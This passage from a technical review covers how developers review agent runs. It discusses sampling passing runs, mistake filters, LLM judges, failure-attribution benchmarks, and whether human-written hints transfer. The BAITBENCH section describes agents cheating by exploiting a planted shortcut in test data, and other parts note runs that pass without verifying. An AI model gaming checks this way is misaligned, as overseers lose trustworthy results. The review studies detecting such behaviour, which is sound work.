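A random sample costs much less. If a fault is present in a share $q$ of passing runs, the chance that a sample of $n$ runs contains at least one case is

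$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If a fault occurs in 2% of passing runs, a sample of 150 has a $1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 0.95$ chance of including at least one case. The sample would take 25 hours to read and contain three cases on average. For the same chance, a reviewer would need to read only 29 runs if the fault occurred in 10% of passing runs, but about 600 if it occurred in 0.5%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find common faults that the outcome check misses, but not rare ones.

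The formula gives the chance that a case is in the sample, but the reader still has to notice it. If a reader recognises the 2% fault only half the time, the chance of finding it in 150 runs falls from 95% to 78%. This is a concern with passing runs because the reader has no failure to explain and may not know the rule the agent broke.

Reading one or two runs from each of many tasks is safer than reading many runs of a few tasks. In the coding study, ten of the 47 tasks accounted for 63% of the Lucky Passes, so a developer who sampled only a few tasks could easily miss most of them. A script can also easily flag passes in which the agent never checked its work, so that the developer can read those first. This was true of 57 of the 122 Lucky Passes, although Sahoo and colleagues don't give the corresponding figure for the better runs.

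*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar compromise. Developers start with the 20 most recent failures and include runs that seem to have succeeded but skipped verification. They then expand the collection to about 100 runs with varied outcomes, tasks, lengths and model versions.

### The missing training experiment

None of these studies tested whether an agent improves when people review the passing runs it trains on. The closest evidence is from *ROSS*, which got better results by leaving faulty steps out of the training on passing runs. This suggests that passing runs contain faults worth dealing with, but in *ROSS* a model did the reviewing.

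Sahoo and colleagues propose training the same model on two equal-sized sets of passing runs, one chosen for good working methods and the other at random, and testing both versions on new tasks. This would show whether selecting better passing runs helps, but not whether people should spend their time reading them.

A fair comparison would give two teams the same agent and the same number of hours, such as 50 each. One team could read 300 failures, and the other 200 failures and 100 randomly chosen passes. Both would write hints for whatever they found and train the agent on the corrections. The comparison would then need to test both trained agents on new tasks and count broken rules as well as outcomes. If it used only the outcome check, an agent that had learned not to restore expired lines could score the same as one that still did.

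## How well do language models judge runs and locate mistakes?

A language model could read all 1,000 of those runs, including the ones that passed, for far less than the cost of 167 hours of a person's time. How much a developer can rely on its answers depends on the question. Models are very good at finding a mistake that someone has already described. They are fairly good at telling whether a run succeeded, with some surprising failures. When asked where a failed run went wrong, they often pick the wrong step. People also disagree about where a run went wrong, so it is hard to say how much worse the models are.

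### Finding a described mistake

A mistake filter has a narrow job, such as finding the steps where an agent lists institutions without removing duplicates. In *Memento No More*, Alakuijala and colleagues report average error rates between 0 and 0.7% for their filters, even though the filters used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which is weak by current standards. The filters needed only about one prompt revision for every two kinds of mistake.

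Even such a low error rate can cause trouble when the mistake is rare. Suppose 10 of 2,000 runs contain it, and the filter finds all 10 but wrongly flags 0.3% of the rest. That adds about 6 false flags, so only 10 of the 16 flagged runs, or about 62%, contain the mistake. In general, if a share $q$ of runs contains the mistake, and the filter has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rq}{rq + f(1-q)}.$$

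The example is close to the real case. In the second round of training on ToolQA, 14 filters flagged 99 states in about 1,900 runs, or about seven per filter. Filters check individual steps rather than whole runs, and the ToolQA runs had between three and four steps each. If the 0.3% applied to each step, the example would have about 21 false flags, and precision would fall to about 32%.

Searching only the failed runs avoids most of the false flags. About 160 runs probably failed before that round. If all 10 cases were among them, the filter could wrongly flag only the other 150, and the expected number of false flags would drop from 6 to about 0.5. But the developer would then miss the same mistake in runs that passed, and catching it there is one of the main reasons to have a filter.

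It also takes many clean runs to show that a false positive rate is this low. *trajectory-judge* points out that, for one of its own judges, a test on 100 clean runs with no false alarms is still compatible with a rate as high as 3.6%. Lowering that limit to 0.3% would take about 1,200 clean runs with no false alarms.

A filter's error rate may also change when the runs change. The same project includes a script that checks whether an agent used its tools in the required order. The script caught all 50 planted violations and raised no false alarms on the clean runs, which another script had generated. But on runs by a real agent, the script flagged 27 of the 47 that passed the project's other rules. Some of those 27 may contain real mistakes, but an agent can also harmlessly look something up twice or in a different order. Developers should therefore measure a filter's error rate on runs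 from the agent they are training, and again after the agent changes.

### Judging success and progress

To judge whether a run succeeded, a model has to work out what the task required and compare that with everything that happened. Lù and colleagues tested a GPT-4o judge in 2025, and three in ten of the runs it passed had actually failed. OSWorld-Pro, from September 2026, shows in more detail what a newer model can do. For that paper, Wang and colleagues collected runs on 305 long computer tasks, each with about nine subgoals that the agent has to complete in order. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. Language models then answered the same questions after reading the whole run, including screenshots, in a single request.

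The scores use F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Wang and colleagues calculate it separately for each answer, such as "feasible" and "infeasible", and average the results, so the rarer answer counts as much as the common one. With its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol compared with people as follows:

| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human |
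|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The model is nearly as good as a person at recognizing finished work. By the end of a run, it had correctly identified the status of 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for people.

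The model was worse at judging feasibility. The annotators marked 15.3% of the cases as infeasible, for example because the agent needed a menu option that didn't exist, while the model marked only 5.1%. A judge that always answered "feasible" would score about 46, so the model's 61.9 is closer to that than to the human score. Wang and colleagues suspect that the question is partly subjective, since an option can seem to be missing until someone opens the right submenu. But two people who labelled the same runs independently reached a kappa of 0.85 on feasibility, so people can agree on most cases. More reasoning didn't help. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.5 and marked 9.7% of cases as infeasible.

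This gap can lead a model to write bad hints. If the judge wrongly treats the menu option as real, the hint will direct the agent to look harder for it, when the agent should have reported that the task couldn't be done.

The weaker score on progress is a problem for training that rewards partial progress. Progress is also ambiguous in some cases, such as when a step adds both a feature and a bug to a program, but people still agreed with each other (kappa of 0.87).

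Judging all 305 tasks cost about $250, or 82 cents per task, while annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each. The smallest model in the family, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged them for $15 and got 91.2% of the final subgoal statuses right, but scored only 52.8 on progress. A developer who only needs to know which subgoals an agent completed could reasonably use the cheaper model. These results all come from one family of models because models from other developers couldn't handle a request with so many screenshots.

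### What the judge can see

Some judges do badly because they don't have the evidence. *trajectory-judge* tests this with a simulated customer-support desk, where a script handles each request correctly in six steps. Software then plants one fault in a copy of the run, such as paying a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible. The measure of how well a judge distinguishes the two is the share of faulty copies it flags minus the share of clean originals it flags. The full set has 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones, and the last column below covers the 251 faulty runs whose clean original was in the set.

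| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Difference between twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, reads only the request and final reply | 61.3% | 33% | 16 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B, told to check every step | 85.7% | 0% | 83 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check every step | 99.0% | 100% | −1 point |
| Eight fixed rules | 66.7% | 0% | 60 points |

The Llama-based judge has the highest recall in the table but is useless because it flags everything. The judge that reads only the reply caught 61% of the faults, but much of that was luck. If 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, only 9% of this judge's flags would be correct.

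Results depended on the judge's instructions as well as the evidence it saw. On faults that left the reply unchanged, the Qwen model separated every faulty run from its twin when it saw all the steps and had to check each one. When it saw the same steps but had to judge only the reply, the difference between faulty runs and their twins fell from 100 points to 69. However, the step-by-step judge often missed invented promises to customers in the reply. The researchers planted four such promises, and the judge caught one of them every time but the other three only once in 42 runs. Taking a majority vote of three answers didn't improve the results.

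These models are small and old, and a current model would probably do better with either set of instructions. But a single planted fault in a tidy six-step run is easier to spot than most real mistakes, and even a current model couldn't detect a skipped eligibility check from a reply that would be the same if the check had been done.

Even the complete record of a run may leave out evidence that a judge with tools could find. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets judges inspect the results of 516 runs on web research, files, databases and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state of the computer, so the judge could open files, run queries or look at the screen.

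With this access, GPT-5-mini's F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. The gain depended heavily on the task. GPT-5-mini improved by 31 points on presentations, where it could look at the slides, but by less than 2 on databases. Giving the judge more turns to investigate helped, but more reasoning didn't reliably help.

A score of 72 or 77 is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that passed every run in a set with as many successes as failures would have an F1 of 67 (50% precision and 100% recall). GPT-5-mini with tools scored about the same, 67.5 and 67.3, on the roughly balanced sets that Shi and colleagues built for files and databases. A stronger model can make up for the lack of tools, at least partly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 just by reading the runs, better than GPT-5-mini with tools. Because of the cost, Shi and colleagues gave tools to only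 two models in their main comparison, neither of them among the strongest at the time, so it isn't clear how much the best judges would gain from tools.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Failure attribution is harder because a wrong step can look fine, and later steps can look wrong only because they relied on it. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with the right data. At step 16, another agent left out *Demon Slayer* when it compared the lists, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. Finding the mistake at step 16 requires comparing what the agent wrote with the table from step 12.

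This run comes from Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Software assembled the teams in 126 of these runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from a hand-built team and tend to be longer. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The standard measure is *step accuracy*, the share of runs in which a method identifies exactly that step. Many papers also report how often a method identifies the right agent, which *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as coarser, because the same agent may act many times in a run.

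Simply giving a model the whole run and asking for the faulty step works badly. In tests that Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, cite for comparison, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, found 38.8% of the steps in the software-built teams' runs and 18.9% in the hand-built team's. FALAT, their own method, breaks the job into stages:

1. A model describes how the task should go. It sees the task, the agents' roles and the wrong final answer, but none of the steps in between, so the agents' faulty reasoning can't mislead it.
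2. The model summarizes the run at several levels of detail and picks out suspicious steps.
3. For each pair of suspicious steps, it decides whether the later one relied on the earlier one, corrected it, repeated it or introduced a new error. This removes steps that only passed on someone else's mistake.
4. It keeps up to three candidates and asks, for each, whether a correction there would have led to the right answer. Then it compares the winner with the steps just before and after it.

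FALAT's best scores were 46.0% on the software-built teams and 29.1% on the hand-built one, each with a different underlying model. Counting answers within five steps of the mistake as correct raised the best score on the hand-built team to 53.4%. The question in step 4 is hypothetical, since nobody reruns the agents with the correction.

DeFA, from October 2026, also traces which steps used the results of which others. Across both parts of Who&When, it found the exact step of the mistake in 48.9% to 52.7% of runs, depending on the model. The same models with a plain prompt found it in 14.7% to 17.9%. The advantage nearly disappears when any answer within three steps of the mistake counts as correct. By that measure, DeFA was right in 71.7% of runs with GLM-5.2 and the plain prompt in 68.5%, while with DeepSeek-V4-Pro the plain prompt was slightly ahead. Most of these runs are short, so three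 steps either way covers much of a run, but plain prompting still seems adequate for telling a person roughly where to look. Placing a hint automatically takes more precision, because the hint has to go in before the agent makes the mistake.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a third method, AgentScope, which has a model check for ten specific kinds of failure instead of answering one open question. These include stopping too early, repeating earlier steps and choosing an action that contradicts the agent's own reasoning. The model checks the relevant steps for each kind, then chooses the one failure that best explains the outcome. On 303 runs with planted faults, AgentScope found the right step in 28.4% to 31.4% of runs with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, compared with 2.0% to 3.6% for a plain judge.

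That is a large gain, but Bi and colleagues planted faults of the same ten kinds that AgentScope looks for. On Who&When, with GPT-4o, AgentScope did better than plain prompting. With GPT-5.1, it was not clearly better than a simple method that goes through the run one step at a time. Both scored 25.4% on the software-built teams, and the simple method was slightly ahead on the hand-built one, at 24.1% against 22.4%. These figures are from tests in which the judge did not have the correct answer to the task.

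Bi and colleagues attribute this to different definitions of "the" mistake. Who&When usually marks the first one. AgentScope looks for the one that most affected the result, which may be a later check that should have caught the problem. Suppose an agent misreads a price, misses the error during a later check, and submits the wrong total. A hint could explain how to read the price at the first step or what to compare at the check. Either hint might fix the run, but the benchmark counts only one of the two steps as the correct answer.

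### Longer runs, and people who disagree

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs from software repair, travel planning, web tasks and similar work. These runs average 156 steps, compared with 22 in Who&When, and in half of them at least 48 steps come after the decisive mistake. In one run, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected an arithmetic error in the food budget, but several reviews missed the hotel mistake, which caused the plan to fail.

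On these runs, five existing methods using the small model DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the exact step in only 2.8% to 13.2% of cases, with FALAT scoring lowest. The same methods and model scored 30.4% to 36.4% on Who&When. RCTA, a new method by Zhang and colleagues, reached 24.1%. It checks whether the error was already in the instruction that an agent was following.

On a subset of 200 runs, switching RCTA from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol raised the share of steps it found only from 27.0% to 30.0%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a plain prompt found 17.0%, more than FALAT's 14.0%. RCTA named the right role in the team in 51.1% of all runs, but always naming the role most often at fault for each type of task would have been right in 40.3%.

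The results so far, with the best method on each set and a plain prompt to the same model, are:

| Failed runs | Exact step, plain prompt | Exact step, best method |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 17.9% | 52.7% (Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2) |
| Runs with ten kinds of planted fault | 3.3% | 31.4% (Bi and colleagues, GPT-5.1) |
| 200 long runs from LongRCA Bench | 17.0% | 30.0% (Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol) |

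In every row, the people who built the winning method also ran the test. FALAT did well in the paper that introduced it but badly in a paper by other researchers, so a developer should expect any of these methods to do worse on new runs than in its original paper.

A score of 100% is also unrealistic, because human readers often disagree about where the mistake is. For LongRCA Bench, 22 computer science graduate students read the runs, and 294 runs had more than one reader. In 310 comparisons between two readers, the readers chose exactly the same step 40.3% of the time, were within five steps of each other 50.3% of the time, and were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Two experts then settled the disagreements, and the team removed cases that remained unclear.

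The model's 30% and the readers' 40% are not directly comparable, because the first measures agreement with a final, carefully checked label and the second measures agreement between two individuals. A rough conversion assumes that each reader independently finds the step in the final label with probability $a$, and that two readers rarely make the same error. They then agree about $a^2$ of the time, and setting $a^2 = 0.403$ gives $a \approx 0.63$. Under these assumptions, one person would match the final label in about 63% of runs, roughly twice as often as the best model result. People are therefore unreliable at this, but probably still much better than the models tested. Newer models could have narrowed the gap.

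Researchers have started to allow for the ambiguity. *RecordRoute* (2026), an attribution method from November, counts an answer as correct if it matches any of the accepted steps for a run. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) proposes learning attribution from failed runs without step labels, on the grounds that these are costly and often ambiguous.

An imperfect diagnosis can still lead to a better agent, which is what ultimately matters for training. Deng and colleagues passed DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. Accuracy on test tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill alone.

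### Why agreement between models proves little

When human labels are expensive and disputed, one alternative is to ask two different models and trust the answer if they agree. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of how far this can be relied on. Agents built prediction models from data with a planted shortcut. In one task, for example, the test data contained near-copies of the training examples, so an agent could score well by looking up the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether each of 1,258 runs had cheated by using the shortcut. The two models agreed on 93.6% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.87.

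If two judges are equally accurate and make their errors independently, the chance that they agree on a yes-or-no question is

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is now the accuracy of each judge. An agreement of 93.6% would then mean that each judge is about 97% accurate. But the judges read the same evidence with the same instructions, and may well have learned similar habits in training, so there is little reason to expect independent errors.

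The human check suggests that the two judges' errors overlap. People labelled 31 runs, chosen mostly because they were difficult. In the 25 where everyone reached a clear verdict, each judge matched the human label 19 times, or 76%. The two judges agreed in 23 of the 25, but in 5 of those 23 the human disagreed with both. If their errors were independent, both judges would be wrong in only one or two of the 25.

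The 76% does not measure accuracy on ordinary runs, which is probably higher. It also rests on few cases, and some of the human labels could be wrong. Some evidence supports the judges, since the runs they marked as cheating did far worse on a hidden set of data than on the visible one, while most other runs did about equally well on both. But the judges could see the hidden scores, so this mainly shows that they used the evidence consistently.

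A high rate of agreement can also hide a difference in standards. In one task the labels were random, so no honest method could do better than chance. The two judges gave the same verdict on 86.4% of these runs, yet GPT-5.4 found cheating in 21.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 11.7%. They differed in how far a score could exceed chance before they counted it as cheating. A developer who switched judges while comparing two versions of an agent could mistake this difference for a change in the agent.

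Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement because at least one of them must be wrong. Prasad and colleagues' judges disagreed on 81 runs. At ten minutes each, a person could read them in less than 14 hours, compared with 210 hours for the full set. Reading only these runs would miss mistakes that both judges make, so the person also has to read some on which the judges agree.

### A test of all three tasks

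None of these projects tested the same judges on all three tasks using the same runs, so it is unclear how much of the drop from near-perfect filters to 30% step accuracy comes from the difference in tasks, and how much from longer runs, different models and less reliable labels.

A better test would use perhaps 300 runs from several agents, including both passes and failures. Three people would independently read each run, check it for mistakes described in a list, decide whether it succeeded and, if it failed, mark the faulty step. Each automated judge would then do the same. For each question, the test would compare how often the judge agrees with a person to how often two people agree. Labelling Who&When took 27 minutes per run. At that rate, the three people would need about 400 hours in total, half the time spent labelling OSReward.

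Rare mistakes would need a separate test, since 300 runs might contain only one or two. Researchers could plant more of them and measure false alarms on many more clean runs.

To test each judge's choice of faulty step without relying only on opinion, the researchers could also correct the agent at that step, let it continue several times and count how often it succeeds. They would need to do the same at the steps that people chose and at a few random ones, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without any correction. If correcting the judge's steps led to as many successes as correcting the human-chosen ones, it would hardly matter that the judge and the people had chosen different steps.

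## Do hints help beyond the cases they were written for?

There is good evidence that a hint helps with the same mistake in other runs. The evidence is mixed for types of question the agent never trained on, and weak for new domains, for example if the hint about duplicate institutions were used with flight records. Finding the faulty step saves little time if the resulting hint fits only one run. In *Memento No More*, each hint took about 19 minutes of human time, however many steps it later corrected.

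### The same mistake in other runs

On ToolQA, Alakuijala and colleagues used 14 hints to correct 99 states in the second round of training, and 18 hints to correct 68 states in the third. The human time per corrected state therefore rose from 2.7 to 5.0 minutes. On OfficeBench, it rose from 3.5 to 7.6 minutes. Some filters matched only one state that needed correcting, such as one where the agent had misread a flight number. Those hints were not reused during training, although the agent may avoid the same mistake later.

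Training on a hint once didn't always remove the mistake. The second- and third-round ToolQA lists both include errors in finding free meeting times and in searching Yelp's business categories. On OfficeBench, several third-round hints repeat second-round ones almost word for word, such as the reminder to print a file's contents after reading it.

The exact wording seems to matter little, so people don't need to spend long polishing it. When Llama rephrased the initial ToolQA hints, the trained agent answered 91.9% of questions correctly, compared with 91.8% with the original wording. Accuracy didn't change by more than 2.3 percentage points on any group of questions. Alakuijala and colleagues didn't repeat this test with the corrective hints.

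### New types of question

The ToolQA agent scored 97.9% on questions from templates it had seen in training. These questions may differ from a training question only in the name of a city. In a separate experiment, Alakuijala and colleagues kept 30% of the templates out of training and tested the agent on those. After three rounds, it beat DeepSeek-V3, which scored 74.6% with all the hints in its prompt, but scored slightly below GPT-4o, which scored 87.1%.

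The agent therefore got at least 12.9% of these questions wrong, about six times its error rate on familiar templates. Part of the difference may be because these questions are harder, since GPT-4o also did worse on them than on the original test set (87.1% against 92.8%). The corrective hints still helped with some new templates. Between the first and third rounds, accuracy rose from 90.8% to 96.6% on the DBLP questions and from 89.8% to 96.6% on the Airbnb questions.

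OfficeBench has no templates, so every test task is new. The corrective hints still added six or seven successes in about 86 test tasks. However, the tasks use the same few applications, and most of the hints are about how to use them.

How widely a hint applies depends a lot on how it is written. One initial ToolQA hint, which begins "Before ending the task, print the final answer to check the value," applies to almost any question. A corrective hint for Airbnb questions begins, "Filter the data only by 'neighbourhood'. Do not do it by any other columns," and continues with Python code for counting the high ratings. It fits only one type of question and is wrong for others about the same data, where the agent should filter by name, neighbourhood and ID, according to another hint.

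The narrow hint saves less work because it takes about as long to find, write and check as a general one, and the next type of question needs another hint. It does have an advantage for training, because an agent that can't work out the right code from general advice may succeed when given most of the solution.

Even correct lessons can fail to help with new tasks. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write lessons from their own failed runs, on tasks that each agent had already failed three times. The agents stored the lessons outside their weights and got no feedback from the outcome check. The lessons helped with some of the failed tasks on a retry but rarely with new ones, even after the agents had worked through a sequence of 800 household tasks.

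Bad diagnosis explains part of this. Zhao and colleagues reviewed lessons written by GPT-5.6 Sol and found that 25% to 39%, depending on the environment, gave the wrong cause. But in four of five set-ups, agents given only lessons that people had verified as correct still did no better on new tasks than agents given no lessons, because the verified lessons were too closely tied to the steps of the original task.

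Lessons from successful runs transferred much better, which is a problem for methods that review only failures. A failed run shows what to avoid, but it may not contain a complete working procedure. The people in *Memento No More* could partly make up for this because they knew the tasks and had the right answers. The agents in this experiment had neither advantage.

Comparing several attempts at the same task may be a good compromise. In *Beyond Self-Reflection*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had two models attempt each customer-service task twice. A third model compared the four runs and wrote lessons, and the first two had to approve each one. The lessons raised an agent's success rate from 76.4% to 85.1% on tasks that weren't used to write them, close to the 86.6% it reached on the tasks that were. Lessons that a model wrote from just one of its own runs brought almost no gain on new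 tasks (76.5%). A person could probably also write a better hint with a successful run of the same task beside the failed one.

### New domains

Alakuijala and colleagues also trained agents on two groups of ToolQA questions and tested them on two others. The scores in the third column are averages over three such training pairs:

| Test questions | Untrained, with tool documentation | Trained on two other groups | Trained on all six groups |
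|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | 50.3% | 76.7% | 96.1% |
| Coffee prices | 85.4% | 87.6% | 99.5% |
| Yelp | 64.4% | 63.8% | 98.9% |
| Flights | 49.4% | 46.1% | 98.3% |

Only Airbnb improved much. Alakuijala and colleagues attribute this to general skills such as loading a database, filtering it and extracting values. Flight questions also require the agent to split flight identifiers into an airline code and a number, and to calculate delays, which it couldn't learn from questions about restaurants or coffee. Results for flights varied from 42.2% to 50.6% depending on the training pair, so the average fall of 3.3 points isn't strong evidence that training hurt performance.

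These domains are also very similar, since all four groups use the same tools on tables of data. Nobody tested the ToolQA agent on OfficeBench or the OfficeBench agent on ToolQA. Training on either set did not visibly harm programming or school mathematics, where scores on standard tests stayed within two points of the original model's.

### What happens as hints accumulate

A developer who keeps every hint in the prompt will eventually overload it. The untrained Llama agent answered 96.9% of ToolQA questions correctly with only the hints for the relevant task group, and 88.4% with the hints for all six groups. The same change lowered the OfficeBench score by 7.8 points. Training avoids the long prompt. The final ToolQA agent read about 5,600 tokens per task, compared with 75,000 for the untrained one. But each round of training starts from the previous round's model and can undo what that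 model learned.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, ran this process for three rounds with small Qwen models that answer questions by searching the web. In each round, the current model attempted the questions, and a language model turned the runs into written notes, which no person checked. Context distillation then trained the next model to work without the notes.

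Notes about particular cases helped in the first round, but the gains soon faded and the model ended up worse than before training. In a sample of these notes, 94% contained names or phrases specific to one question and only 4% contained a reusable strategy. Of the more general notes, 84% did. General notes gave longer-lasting gains, but only under some conditions. These are the 4-billion-parameter model's scores on WebWalkerQA, where it scored 16.6% before training:

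| Author of the notes | Notes the teacher saw | Runs used for training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same Qwen model | Same notes throughout | Teacher's | 21.0% | 18.7% | 8.5% |
| The same Qwen model | Chosen for each step | Teacher's | 29.0% | 28.5% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Same notes throughout | Teacher's | 25.9% | 31.0% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Chosen for each step | Teacher's | 30.6% | 30.7% | 33.1% |
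| DeepSeek-V4 | Chosen for each step | Student's | 35.0% | 32.4% | 31.5% |

When the teacher saw the same notes throughout a run, the third-round model did worse than the untrained one, even when a much stronger model wrote the notes. Chen and colleagues found that models trained this way often stopped searching. The third-round model answered without using any tool in 64% of cases, probably because the teacher had seen advice about finishing a task before the task had started. This never happened when a model chose the notes for each step. A mistake filter has the same advantage because it adds a hint only where the mistake occurs.

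Training on the student's own runs gave the best result after one round, but the score then declined. Training on the teacher's runs started lower but held up better. This difference may not come only from whose runs were used, because Chen and colleagues kept only the teacher's successful runs and used a different direction of the KL divergence for each method. A gap of two or three points could also be due to chance, since the model answered each test question only once.

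The best setting for repeated training also improved scores on less familiar questions. The score rose from 13.6% to 33.3% on GAIA, a general test for AI assistants, but only from 4.5% to 5.9% on a set of Chinese web-search questions.

*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* combines the two kinds of run. The method keeps the student's run up to the mistake, has the teacher use a hint to rewrite only the faulty part, and trains the student on the rewritten part. *Memento No More* places its corrections in much the same way, but people write its hints.

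The paper gives a good reason for having the teacher write the correction. If the student never takes the right action, its own runs give the teacher few chances to show it what comes next. On mathematics problems the student had failed in all 128 attempts, training on the student's own runs barely helped, while training on the teacher's solutions helped a lot.

On WebShop's shopping tasks, the localized method raised an agent's success from 18.0% to 52.4%, while the best alternative reached 46.8%. On household tasks in unfamiliar rooms, success rose from 22.9% to 33.1%, while the best alternative reached 25.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run. Correcting the agent's run at a random point worked less well, and so did training on everything the teacher wrote after the correction.

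The localized method also changed the model less. On the household tasks, about 30% of the weights examined had changed noticeably after 100 training steps, compared with 39% for training on the student's runs and 59% for the teacher's. Smaller changes might help a model keep what it learned from earlier hints, but the paper doesn't test the model on old tasks after it has learned new ones.

Another experiment in the same paper raises doubts about what any of these agents learn from hints, because success can rise after training for reasons unrelated to the hints' content. The researchers trained a model on its own mathematics solutions, with a teacher that had seen the correct answer, and average accuracy rose by 10.6 points. When they instead told the teacher only to keep its reasoning brief, accuracy rose by 17.5 points. Even wrong solutions in the teacher's prompt led to substantial gains.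 *Memento No More* had no comparison group with irrelevant hints, so some of its improvement may have come from the extra training.

### How a wrong hint spreads

One OfficeBench hint reads, "Do not use loops (e.g., for or while) to iterate over emails." This is reasonable in a small test mailbox, because it makes the agent read each message instead of searching for a keyword, but it would be bad advice in a mailbox with 4,000 messages. Software adds the hint at every state its filter flags, so one person's misjudgement can become dozens of training examples. A more accurate filter makes this worse, because it finds more of the states where the bad hint seems to apply.

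Mistakes in hints can be easy to overlook. The published Airbnb hint about ratings describes counting those above 4.5, but its code counts every rating of 4 or more. Accuracy on Airbnb questions still rose from 89.5% to 96.1% in that round, so the code may well match the stored answers. An agent that learned this code could miscount for a user who wanted only ratings above 4.5.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much a wrong lesson in the prompt harms an agent's performance. They chose new retail tasks for which the agent's memory returned a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong. The agent succeeded in 40% of 60 runs with the wrong lesson, 55% with the lesson removed and 65% with it corrected. The results don't show how often memory returns a wrong lesson, because the test included only tasks where it did.

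Wrong lessons can also spread from run to run. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that copy an error from a stored run and then store the new run, which passes the error on to later tasks. It also warns that some bad records get into memory even when people inspect the runs. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) raises the concern that a faulty rule shapes a run, and a model then extracts the same rule from that run as if it were new evidence.

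A hint can also become wrong after someone has checked it. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on tasks that depended on what they had learned earlier in a conversation. When what they had learned was out of date, their success rate was 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. When it was still valid, their success rate stayed between 97% and 100%.

A developer can read and delete a lesson stored in a prompt or a memory file, but once the agent has been trained on it, there is no text to delete. Alakuijala and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge in a model's weights is "not directly interpretable or externally auditable". The trained agent also does most of the reviewing in the next round, so it may fail to flag a bad habit it has learned.

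The developer can still go back to the model from before that round, remove the examples that came from the bad hint and train again. The second and third rounds on ToolQA took only 1.25 and 2.5 hours of computing. But the developer needs a record of which hint produced each example, and someone has to suspect the hint first.

### What the safeguards achieve

The most direct protection is to check the corrected steps before training on them. This check led people to revise about half of the hints in *Memento No More*, but Alakuijala and colleagues didn't train an agent on unchecked hints for comparison. The check would also miss the problem with the email hint if all the sampled mailboxes were small. Including a few cases from outside the training tasks would help catch such problems.

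Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of having two models check the lessons. The share of correct lessons rose from 80% of those proposed to 96.5% of those both models approved. The check removed 88% of the wrong lessons but also 18% of the correct ones. On retail tasks, the check raised success only from 87.1% to 88.6%, so most of the benefit came from how the models had written the lessons.

Two other safeguards protect existing skills but don't catch wrong hints. In one, Alakuijala and colleagues added ordinary runs from tasks with few corrections to the later training rounds. By the third round on ToolQA, two thirds of the training examples came from such runs. This balancing raised final success by 1.4 points on ToolQA and 1.5 on OfficeBench.

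They also left some of the initial hints in the student's prompt during the first round. The student scored 82.8% on OfficeBench when each section of the hints was hidden 90% of the time, 79.4% when it never saw any hints, and 77.2% when it saw half of them. The 82.8% figure has a standard error of 3.2 points, so its advantage over hiding everything could be chance. Hiding 90% also worked best on ToolQA.

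### Hours per new type of task

Whether hints remain cheap on a larger scale depends on how many mistakes in a new type of task the existing hints already prevent. Suppose there are $K$ types of task, each with $m$ kinds of mistake, and earlier hints take care of a share $r$ of them. At 19 minutes per new hint, the human time in hours is roughly

$$H = \frac{19}{60}\, m K (1-r).$$

For 100 types of task with three kinds of mistake each, this gives 95 hours if nothing transfers and 19 hours if 80% does. The transfer results suggest that $r$ could be fairly high for new questions about a familiar database and close to zero for questions about flights after training on coffee prices. Alakuijala and colleagues expect the amount of supervision to grow with the number and complexity of tasks.

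The results so far can't show how fast the human work grows as task types are added, because each agent trained on a fixed set of tasks. A proper test would start with five types of task and add more until there were 40 or 80. After each addition, people would write hints until the agent reached a fixed success rate, perhaps 90%, on new questions of that type. Researchers would record the hours this took, including time spent finding failures and repairing old hints, and test the agent again on all the earlier types.

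If the hours per new type fell, the hints would be teaching skills that carry over. If they stayed level, each type would need its own hints. Rising hours or falling scores on old tasks would mean the hints were interfering with each other. A second agent should receive the same amount of training with irrelevant hints, to separate the effect of what people taught from that of the extra training.

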